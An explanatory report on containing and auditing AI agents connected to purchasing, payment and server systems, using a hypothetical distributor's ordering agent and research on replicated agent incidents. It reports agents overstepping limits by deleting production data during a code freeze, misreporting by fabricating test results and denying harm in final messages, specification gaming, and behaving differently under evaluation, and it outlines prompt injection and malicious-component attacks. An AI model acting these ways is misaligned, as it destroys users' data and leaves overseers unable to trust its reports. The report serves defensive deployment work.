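# Containing and auditing AI decisions in operational systems

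## What does it mean to wire a model's output into an operational system?

Companies and public bodies now connect AI models to systems that order stock, change server settings, move money and adjust plant equipment. The model produces a *decision output*, which is a prediction, recommendation or command that a workflow or machine acts on. An *operational system* is one whose state matters outside the model, such as a database, a payment system, a server fleet or a factory. When the two are connected, a wrong output can spend money, delete records or spoil goods before anyone has looked at it.

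Two kinds of safeguard deal with this. *Containment* places technical limits on what a model's outputs can reach or change, regardless of what the model does. *Auditing* means reconstructing past decisions from evidence and judging them against a stated rule. Both apply to predictive models, which turn data into a figure such as next week's demand, and to *agents*, programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses a model in its own operations, as distinct from the model's developer. The deployer makes most of the choices about how far an output can reach.

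### From a stock count to a purchase order

A hypothetical food distributor uses an AI agent to restock its warehouse. The agent issues 400 purchase orders in an eight-hour day, averaging $5,000 each. It therefore places an order every 72 seconds and spends $250,000 an hour, or $2 million a day.

An order begins when an item's stock count falls below a threshold. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that five other government cyber security agencies co-wrote, calls this kind of condition a trigger. The program around the model then gathers the stock level, recent sales, a demand forecast and the supplier's price list, and passes them to the language model. The model returns a structured request, which does not yet change anything outside the program. The request names a tool ("create purchase order") and fills in its fields with 200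 units at $25 each, $5,000 in total.

The tool, which is ordinary software, translates the request into the format the purchasing system accepts and attaches a credential, typically a secret token that identifies the agent. The purchasing system checks that the token allows the agent to create orders, but it does not check whether 200 is a sensible quantity unless someone has added a rule for that. It then records the order and sends it to the supplier, whose staff load a truck. The tool passes a confirmation number back to the model, and the agent moves on to the next item.

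*Authority* is the set of actions that a model's outputs can cause without further permission. It comes from the tools and credentials the model is given, so the same model can be harmless in one company and dangerous in another. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools into perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the agent). An agent without action tools cannot place an order, but it can still mislead the buyer who does.

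### Four arrangements

Published scales of autonomy mostly describe the human's role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces one with five levels, from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous agent. For containment, it is more useful to ask what must happen before an output takes effect.

| Arrangement | What turns the output into an action | At the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person reads it and does the work | A buyer sees a suggested quantity and types the order herself |
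| Proposal awaiting approval | A person accepts it and software carries it out | The agent drafts the order and a buyer releases it |
| Automatic action within limits | Software acts at once unless a limit blocks it | The agent issues any order under $20,000 |
| Continuous control | A machine follows a stream of outputs | A model resets the cold store's cooling every minute |

One product can use several of these arrangements. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found browser agents that act on their own except at steps such as logging in or paying, where they ask for confirmation. A deployer therefore has to choose an arrangement for each type of action.

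Speed matters least for advice, which takes effect no faster than a person can act on it. Approval is supposed to work at human pace too, but a buyer who gave two minutes to each of 400 orders would need more than 13 hours a day, so the business either slows down or reviews each order less carefully. With automatic action, the loss grows until somebody notices. Two hours of bad orders at the usual rate of one every 72 seconds comes to $500,000, and software stuck in a loop could issue the day's 400 orders in minutes. Under continuous control, a single bad output hardly matters because the next one replaces it. A long run of outputs that err in the same direction is more harmful, and could happen if a temperature sensor jams. A deployer most needs a *safe fallback* here, which is a simpler, trusted controller or procedure that takes over when the model's output is missing or fails a check.

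Whether an action can be reversed depends on how far its effects have spread. A buyer can cancel an order before the supplier accepts it, but once the truck has left, there may be a return fee, and fresh fish can't be returned at all. Restoring yesterday's database does not bring the truck back. In the cold store, the setting can be reversed in a second, but the thawed stock is still ruined. An irreversible action can also look minor. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that, while carrying out its user's request, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it.

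Deployers most easily overlook how much an agent can access. An agent that gives advice needs only to read data, though it could still leak that data. An agent that acts may have a narrow tool that can only create purchase orders, or a general-purpose one, such as a logged-in web browser, that can do whatever the login allows. The six-agency guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. The distributor would build something close to this agent if it put convenience first.

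### Where the controls sit

The first control is to limit what the agent's credential allows. The distributor's token could permit orders to approved suppliers, up to $20,000 each and $2.5 million a day, but not changes to bank details or invoice approvals. This follows the principle of *least privilege*, which gives a program only the access its present task needs. The purchasing system enforces the limits, so they apply whatever text the model produces. If the agent also runs code, a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with restricted files, network and credentials, similarly limits what that code can access on the computer where it runs.

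A *pre-execution check* sits between the model and the purchasing system, and allows, blocks or escalates each proposed order. Suppose the model orders cases of twelve when it should order single units. An order meant for 200 units becomes an order for 2,400, costing $60,000, and a spending ceiling blocks it. The same error on an order for 50 units costs $15,000, which is below the ceiling, but a check that compares quantities with past sales would catch it.

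*Monitoring* means watching inputs, actions and outcomes during operation to detect failures. The distributor would track hourly spending and also the stock on the shelves, because a slow build-up of one item may not show in any single order. A manager has to be able to stop the model regardless of what it outputs, by revoking the token so that the purchasing system rejects the next request. Holding outgoing orders for half an hour before they reach suppliers also helps, because at the normal pace a buyer can then still withdraw about 25 orders, worth $125,000.

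The log needs an entry from every stage: the input data, the model version, the request, the result of the check, the identity behind the credential and the purchasing system's reply. An auditor will want the log to be *tamper-evident*, meaning that later changes to it can be detected. Before the agent issues real orders, the distributor can run it in *shadow mode*, feeding it live data and recording what it would have bought.

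### Three sources of failure

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the AI developer secures its own agents. It sorts the risks by whether they start with the user, the model or an outside attacker.

User misuse can be malicious or careless. A hurried buyer might tell the agent to split a $60,000 order into four so that each part falls under the ceiling. In an example from the six-agency guidance, an insider asks a patching agent to update every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

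Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. An agent whose goal is to never run out of stock might buy six months' supply of everything. The guidance gives a similar example, in which an agent disables security updates because reboots would reduce uptime. It uses the usual term for this, specification gaming.

An outsider can attack through the material the agent reads. *Prompt injection* is text placed in that material, such as a hidden line in a supplier's price list, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. An attacker can also steal the token and bypass the model.

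In all these cases the purchasing system receives a well-formed order with a valid token. Better training reduces misbehaviour and makes injection harder, but does much less to stop a bad instruction from an authorised user. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on the user's intent, and when the user types the instruction there may be nothing anomalous to detect. A spending ceiling works regardless of the cause, but it doesn't block anything below it, including a hundred bad orders at $5,000 each.

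### Why a more accurate model can do more damage

An agent's *blast radius* is the most damage that one failure could do before someone stops it. Accuracy puts no bound on that. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the distinction explicit by scoring an agent's safety as

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

where a violation is a breach of a set constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, and severity is 0.25 for low harm, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits low-harm violations in 2% of its tasks scores 0.995. So does an agent that commits high-harm violations in 0.5% of its tasks. Most people would not regard the two as interchangeable, and Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging hides rare catastrophes. They also found, across 15 models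 and two benchmarks, that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Deployers tend to respond to a better model by giving it more to do. Anthropic reports that a year earlier it would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It treats risk as the likelihood of a failure combined with the damage the failure could do, and says that training has reduced the likelihood while the potential damage grows with capabilities and access. If the distributor's model gets 2% of 400 daily orders wrong and the ceiling is $20,000 per order, those eight orders could cost at most $160,000 a day. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5% and management responds by raising the ceiling to $200,000, the two wrong orders could cost up to $400,000.

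Management causes that increase, and a company that left the ceiling alone would be safer. But capability itself also has an effect. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes and are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it held back from general release in April 2026, Anthropic reported that reckless or destructive actions were uniquely rare, but that their consequences were more dramatic than in less capable models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the developer's analogy that a seasoned mountain guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because clients follow the seasoned guide onto harder ground.

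### How much authority deployers grant

The most detailed evidence on agents in production suggests that teams deploy them cautiously. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners behind 86 deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. In 68% of the systems whose practitioners answered the question, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows with a predefined structure. One team let its agent write bug reports but not touch the production servers. The sample drew disproportionately on the researchers' professional networks, and the figures are now more than a year old. Step counts also don't reliably show how much authority an agent has, since an agent that stops after three steps may have released a payment on the second.

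Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the 73% is an upper bound. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not stopped watching. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are usually easier to test for and undo than a wrongly shipped order.

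The tools are changing faster. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of published tool packages that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A download shows only that someone installed a tool, and many of these installations may be developers' experiments.

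Surveys of managers are weaker evidence, partly because the questions are vague. Fortune (2025) reported that 43% of 603 business and technology leaders surveyed in July 2025 trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks. PYMNTS (2026) found that the share of chief product officers refusing agents "meaningful autonomy" fell from 98.3% to 63.3% between August and November 2025, a swing large enough to raise doubts about what respondents understood by the phrase. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of one software organisation, found that 32 of 33 respondents said their agent could execute actions, but this question about capability did not establish whether they used that ability or how closely anyone supervised it.

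There is more agreement that organisations give agents access without adequate controls. Roughly 80% of the organisations that Deloitte surveyed for its 2026 report on enterprise AI lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear boundaries on which decisions an agent may make alone. In the survey behind Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, most respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, and most said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. The distributor's replenishment agent would inherit access in this way if it ran on a senior buyer's login. The setup would work on the first day, but the agent could then do anything the buyer can, including adding a new supplier and changing where payments are sent.

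## What has gone wrong, and why?

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a software development company. He had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes to the software, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. Even so, the agent deleted the application's live production database. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025).

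Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduced. Within days his company began automatically separating development and production databases. It also improved its rollback system and introduced a planning-only mode that keeps the agent away from live code.

Two explanations fit these facts, and they call for different remedies. If the agent understood an instruction and ignored it, the developer needs to train a more obedient model. If the agent's development work shared a database with the live site, the deployer can give the agent a separate one, so that even a disobedient agent can't delete the live data. Public accounts of agent failures usually describe the damage in detail but don't establish which kind of cause was responsible.

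### Rebuilding an incident without its suspected cause

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) introduces ROGUE-AI, a method for testing such explanations. The researchers, at Texas A&M University, rebuild a reported incident offline, make a second version that lacks only the suspected cause, and run current models in both.

AI agents do most of the work. In six rounds of web searches, they found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. A verifying agent compared each one with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own postmortem. It confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, date or model name. Sources contradicted two records, and seven remained unconfirmed. Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 met the criteria for rebuilding: an action chosen by the agent in the incident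 had caused the harm, and reproducing it would not require training a model. The research agents turned 96 of these incidents into 108 replications, at $3.28 each.

For each model, Wang and colleagues estimate how much the suspected cause, or hazard, adds to the chance of harm:

τ = Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

Here "do" means that the experimenters added or removed the hazard themselves instead of observing where it occurred. The version without the hazard is the matched control. It keeps whatever made the harmful action attractive, so a difference in results between the two versions is evidence that the hazard caused it, rather than a change in the task.

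In the Replit replication, the agent's standing instructions declare a code freeze, and the user reports a broken search in a demo application. According to a project file, preview, test and production share one database, and the test setup recreates a table in it. If the agent fixes the search and then runs the tests, as most programmers would, it deletes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

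Ordinary code then checks the final state of the environment to determine whether harm occurred. This check doesn't rely on the agent's own account, because an agent may omit or deny the harm, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did in its final message in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions. Before any real test, code also runs a scripted reckless agent through both versions. That agent must cause harm when the hazard is present and be unable to cause it in the control.

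Current models deleted the Replit records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. However, GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 60 repeated sessions. When Wang and colleagues ran the same test in two programming tools, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, the models asked for permission under the freeze. The comparison with the control sessions is good evidence that a shared database can lead a current model to make such a deletion. It cannot show what Replit's agent did in July 2025, because the researchers had no access to the company's logs.

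### How often models repeated the mistakes

The main experiment covered five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-luna. Each ran three times in every version of every replication. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard present, and in at most 1% of control sessions. A later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications where it produced usable results, compared with 15% to 35% for the original five on the same set.

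These percentages come from incident sessions, each of which places a known hazard in the agent's path. Most working sessions contain no such hazard, so the percentages are not the chance that a deployed agent will fail on a given day. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between the five models explained 2%. A deployer can therefore expect to gain much less from swapping one of these models for another than from removing the shared database.

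Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 96 of the 108 replications, or 89%. They count a replication as reproduced if a model causes harm in at least one session. The five main models reproduced 57 (53%). Older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, reproduced another 23 without any change to the test. These included a cryptocurrency transfer of $441,000 in which an agent had confused its units, much as the distributor's agent might confuse cases with single items. The researchers reproduced the last 16 only in later rounds of repairs to the test, for instance after they gave the agent more turns or restored a product detail that the original report had left out. The 89% is best taken as a measure of how well the method can rebuild incidents, since it includes many mistakes that the five main models did not make.

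### Harm without an attacker

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in the real world, and 62 of those had no attacker. Only two were prompt injection. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that security researchers had shown to work on shipped products were prompt injection.

Data loss was the most common real-world harm, with 32 cases. Most often, the agent had acted on the wrong target, such as the production database instead of a test copy (23 cases), or taken a drastic step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require (21 cases). One AI personal assistant was told only to suggest which emails to delete, but it lost that instruction when it condensed its working memory, and it deleted more than 200 emails. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) describes a coding agent that wiped a company's data in an attempt to fix a problem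 during a routine task. The catalogue also contains the July 2026 intrusion into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation with no attacker directing them.

AI models assigned these labels, so the counts are slightly uncertain. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, it agreed in 66 cases on whether an attacker was present.

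The replications allow causes to be compared under controlled conditions. Some replications count under two causes, and each range runs from the least affected of the five models to the most affected.

| Type of replication | Number | Sessions with harm when the hazard was present |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 48 | 20–31% |
| Any attacker | 60 | 13–37% |
| Prompt injection and other untrusted instructions | 43 | 0–28% |
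| Malicious or altered component | 13 | 49–73% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29–44% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 17–21% |

As a group, the replications with an attacker caused more harm than those without one for three of the five models, mainly because of malicious or altered components. These are tools, add-ons or servers that were malicious from the start or that somebody changed after the user approved them. Prompt injection alone caused less harm than the replications without an attacker for all five models.

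Models have become fairly good at refusing suspicious text. Twelve replications rebuilt published injection attacks on shipped products, and the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions, although the injected text often reached them. A component is harder to refuse because the user has asked for it. The agent installs it and follows its setup instructions, as the component's author intended. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious add-on's installer in three of three sessions, and it sent mail through a server that secretly added another recipient, also in three of three. In two of the replications, a hostile mail server copied every message, so any email counted as harm. Those two measure the component more than the model's judgement. Even so, a deployer who screens incoming text for injected instructions but lets the agent install whatever it finds leaves the riskier route open.

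### Why the agents went ahead

Wang and colleagues tested what led agents to the harmful step by changing one element at a time in the 7 to 11 replications that each model repeated most often. Unchanged, these replications produced harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. Restating the rule in the user's message, where there was a rule, left harm at 67% to 80%. Providing a safe way to do the job made little difference if the agent had to discover it, but naming it in the task cut harm to between 17% and 60%.

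Adding a warning after each tool output that stated the hazard and its consequence lowered harm for every model. For Replit, the warning said that the tests would drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models did so in at most 62% of sessions. A neutral note of the same length left harm between 83% and 98%, so the warning worked because of its content, not because it interrupted the model. However, someone has to know about a hazard before they can write the warning, and a deployer who knows that the tests drop the production database would do better to move the tests.

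The researchers also returned to the first harmful step in 208 harmful sessions and had the same model choose again, changing one thing each time. At least one change removed the harm in 118 sessions. In 94 of these 118, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. This supports the view that most agents that caused harm were doing their job and missed something. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the hazard and took the step anyway in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49. Those two models would still have caused much of the damage if they had been better informed.

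### Which defences held up

Wang and colleagues reran 62 of the replications with defences taken from the incident reports or vendors' fixes. For 25 of these they also wrote an adaptive variant, in which the same harmful action takes a different form, as it might if an attacker knew about the defence. The table totals the sessions across all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in the adaptive variant |
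|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from and where it is going | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Comparing the defences with the 18% to 33% in the main experiment makes them all look somewhat stronger than they are. The defended replications are only a subset, and some of them may have caused little harm even without the defences.

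Checks on tools did worst in the adaptive variants when they matched the wording or form of an action. One check blocked pages that a website had listed as off limits to automated visitors. The variant put the same data on an unlisted page, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it every time. Another check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed a request to send the balances as an attachment. The category also includes narrow credentials and spending caps, which don't depend on wording, so the category's 28% figure is a poor guide to how well the distributor's $20,000 ceiling would work.

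Whether a check prevents harm can depend on what it examines. In one replication, a supplier altered a tool after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it was tied to a cryptographic fingerprint of the tool's description, which changes whenever the text does.

Confirmation has a perfect score because its approver was unrealistically good. The approver was a simulated user that accepted only the actions the task required. It could not get tired or approve the 300th order of the day without checking, and nobody tried to deceive it. The test therefore shows how well approval works when every decision is correct, but it did not measure how often a real buyer would decide correctly. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234).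 The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation, though on different mixes of replications.

### When the cause is in dispute

A replication can be no better than the account it starts from, and the people involved often disagree about that account. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises Financial Times reporting that put the interruption at 13 hours and traced it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but this time it had an engineer's permissions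 and needed no approval.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to a login) could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

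The two accounts are closer than the argument around them suggests. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which does not deny that Kiro was involved, and both sides describe permissions that were too broad. They disagree about whether to call the permissions or the AI tool the cause. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion whoever attempted it, but an engineer working without the tool might never have attempted it. Wang and colleagues tried to test this second possibility but could not reproduce the incident. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the environment in 30 repeated sessions, and no model reproduced the cloud version even after repairs. They attribute most such failures to reports that omit the conversation and tool outputs leading up to the harmful command. A narrower role is the right remedy on either account, so the question matters less for a deployer than for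 Amazon's reputation.

Outsiders cannot be sure how many AWS incidents there were. The Financial Times reported an earlier one, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false. Gizmodo attributes the earlier incident to Kiro and reports that it affected no customer-facing service, while Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* names a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed reports that an internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon maintained that only one of those incidents had involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

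On 14 October 2026, Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, relayed a report from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a reality show. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said that the production company had let the agent into its server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about any AI. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found that a person deleted the show, a backup failed and no AI was involved. This is one of the two contradicted records in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. TV4, like Amazon, was giving an account of its own incident, but the original claim rested only on anonymous sources. A count based on the headlines of 14 October would have included an agent failure that, on the best evidence available, never happened.

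### Why incident reports cannot give a failure rate

Public reports leave out nearly all the times when nothing went wrong, which is a harder problem than false reports, since those can be corrected. Ten reported deletions could have come from ten thousand agent sessions, a rate of 0.1%, or from ten million, a rate of 0.0001%.

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of source and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each record has a supporting source and a word-for-word quotation, which shows that somebody made a claim but not that the claim is true.

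A real person or organisation suffered harm in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. That percentage mostly reflects who publishes. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 attacks and failures from the field, but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. If researchers published another 285 demonstrations with the same low rate of harm, the overall share would drop to 24% even if the agents that companies use stayed the same. A few prolific publishers also have a large influence. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved harm, and the share rises to 40% without the ten largest sources.

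The registry's figures on autonomy could easily be misread as proof that approval works. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about agents that needed approval and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But the approval group contains only 25 records, and 23 of them are disclosures or demonstrations, which rarely involve harm whatever the agent's autonomy. Sources also seldom mention a control that worked, and for 390 of the 487 records they give no information on how any control performed.

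Trends have the same weakness. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, or there may be more of them and more journalists looking for their mistakes.

Whether most harm has no attacker depends on what one counts. There was no attacker in 62 of 72 real-world cases in ROGUE-AI (86%), but in the registry, the same was true of only 34 of the 81 harmful events in which a generative agent acted (42%). For ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group and exclude agents whose owners were malicious, which raises their share. For the registry, Kumar and colleagues include deliberate misuse, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Accidents account for a large part of the harm in both collections, but they are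 the overwhelming majority only under ROGUE-AI's narrower counting rules.

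## How is a model's output connected to a workflow or a supply chain?

The agent that confused its units and transferred $441,000 in cryptocurrency had sent a request that the payment software could read and carry out. Software acts on the numbers it receives, even when the model has produced the wrong ones. Whoever connects a model to a workflow therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a valid output and what happens if none arrives. These decisions make up the *output contract*, which ordinary code enforces before a request reaches the operational system.

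### What an output contract contains

A contract for the distributor's purchase orders might look like this.

| Field | Rule | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Item and supplier | Both match codes in the purchasing system | A product that doesn't exist |
| Quantity | A whole number from 0 to 1,000 | "About 200", or an extra zero |
| Unit | "Single" or "case of 12", as in the supplier's listing | A quantity in singles that the supplier reads as cases |
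| Expected price | Within 10% of the current price list | An old price or a misplaced decimal point |
| Time of the stock count | No more than an hour ago | An order that ignores this morning's delivery |
| Request number | New for each order, unchanged on a retry | A second order after a lost connection |

Language models usually fill in these fields using JSON, a text format for labelled data, and they don't always do it correctly. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) asked agents in a simulated supply chain for one labelled number per turn. Two of the models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. Newer models do much better. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) collected 6,640 replies from Claude Sonnet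 5.5, of which 11 contained a second order, one to three units smaller than the first. Their program used the first order, which hardly matters in a simulation, but a real purchasing program would do better to reject such a reply because it can't determine which order is correct.

Limits in a model's instructions can be vague. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. Willison's *Project Vend* reports that the instructions said the shop's machine held about 30 of each product and added, "Do not make orders excessively larger than this". Claude had to interpret "excessively", which would not be necessary if code refused any quantity above 30.

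A well-formed order can still be based on old data. If 200 units arrived at dawn and the agent reads last night's stock count, it may order another 200. The Australian Signals Directorate lists message freshness checks among the things an organisation needs before it introduces agents.

Duplicate orders often start with a lost connection. The tool sends a $5,000 order, the confirmation never comes back, and the tool sends the order again. If both attempts carry the same request number, the purchasing system can match them and return the original confirmation. The request number doesn't prevent a duplicate when the agent has no record of its earlier order and orders the same goods again, because the new order gets a new number. To catch that, the program has to compare each request with the orders already open.

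Finally, the model's service may be down, or its reply may fail the contract. The agent should have to send an explicit zero when an item needs no order, because a missing order could otherwise mean either that the shelf is full or that the program crashed. The six-agency guidance recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person in uncertain situations. That works well for a payment, which can usually wait, but a missed bread order means empty shelves the next morning. The distributor therefore also needs a safe fallback, such as a rule that tops each item up to a fixed level. It may lose little by using one. In the simulation by Joo and colleagues, a rule of this kind ran the supply chain at lower cost in normal conditions than any of the four language models tested.

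Like the spending ceiling, a contract lets through any bad order that stays within its limits.

### From past data to live orders

Before an agent spends money, the distributor can test it in stages, each closer to real operation than the last.

The quickest test is replay, which means running the model on last year's data and comparing its orders with what customers bought. Replaying a year of decisions might take an afternoon, and it exposes broken formats, confused units and poor forecasts. But the sales records depend on what the buyers ordered at the time. If the shop ran out of salmon at noon, the records don't show how many customers asked for it that afternoon. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents *InventoryBench*, a set of 1,320 ordering problems built partly from real sales data. The benchmark assumes that the decision-maker sees the full demand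 even when stock has run out, although few shops do.

A simulation responds to the model's orders, so mistakes can build up. Testers can also repeat a rare event, such as a port closure, as often as they like. *MANGO Arena* (2026) is a simulated supply chain in which a rule engine blocks and logs every attempted violation, so researchers can count agents' attempts as well as their completed actions. A low average cost can hide empty shelves. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests language models in five inventory settings, also tracks stockout rates and how quickly stock turns over.

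A simulation is limited to what its builders thought of. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generated test scenarios for regulated industries from structured descriptions of the rules. Their method covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, and a common method that invents user personas covered 33.1%, so both missed more than half.

Shadow mode exposes a model to the oddities of live data. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent in shadow mode to screen new customers for money laundering. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulated test then showed that the cause was a rule that removed accents from Vietnamese names. Shadow mode also requires someone who knows the right answers, because otherwise the two missed matches would have looked like correctly cleared customers.

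Shadow mode tests single decisions much better than sequences. Suppose the model proposes 200 units on Monday and nobody places the order. On Tuesday the shelf is still low, so the model proposes 200 again. Adding up the proposals would make the model appear to order far too much, but judging each one alone would hide a real tendency to order twice. The stock it sees each morning results from the buyers' decisions, not its own. Suppliers don't react to its orders either, and customers don't react to its prices.

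Those reactions begin when the agent places a small share of the real orders. If it places 5% of the distributor's orders, it sends 20 a day, worth $100,000. The distributor learns whether suppliers accept them, whether the goods fit in the warehouse and how staff deal with mistakes, but not what happens at full volume. Twenty orders won't exhaust a supplier's stock, but 400 might, and a buyer will probably read 20 orders more carefully than 400.

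### What the six agencies advise

CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. Under the guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of automating it.

The agencies recommend deploying agents in phases, starting with restricted interfaces or a sandbox and gradually increasing access and autonomy. Continuous evaluation should determine when to expand or reduce an agent's scope. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and an agent cleared for low-risk work should be unable to give itself riskier work. The agencies also want agents tested at each level of autonomy and as their model, tools and access change. They warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which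 is a reason to keep checking them after the trial ends.

The distributor could start with cleaning supplies from a supplier that accepts returns, and leave fresh fish until much later. But spending $2 million a day is not a low-risk task, so on a strict reading of the guidance the full plan would never qualify. The guidance describes widening autonomy but doesn't specify when a widened task stops being low-risk, or set a numerical threshold for moving to the next phase. Tuan and Sanyal propose one way to fill that gap. They define four levels, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that reports after it has acted, and require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each successive level. They leave the number of scenarios and the pass marks to the deployer.

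### What 3,000 clean orders prove

Suppose buyers check 3,000 of the agent's orders and find no errors. If the true error rate is r and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − r)^3000. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^3000 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

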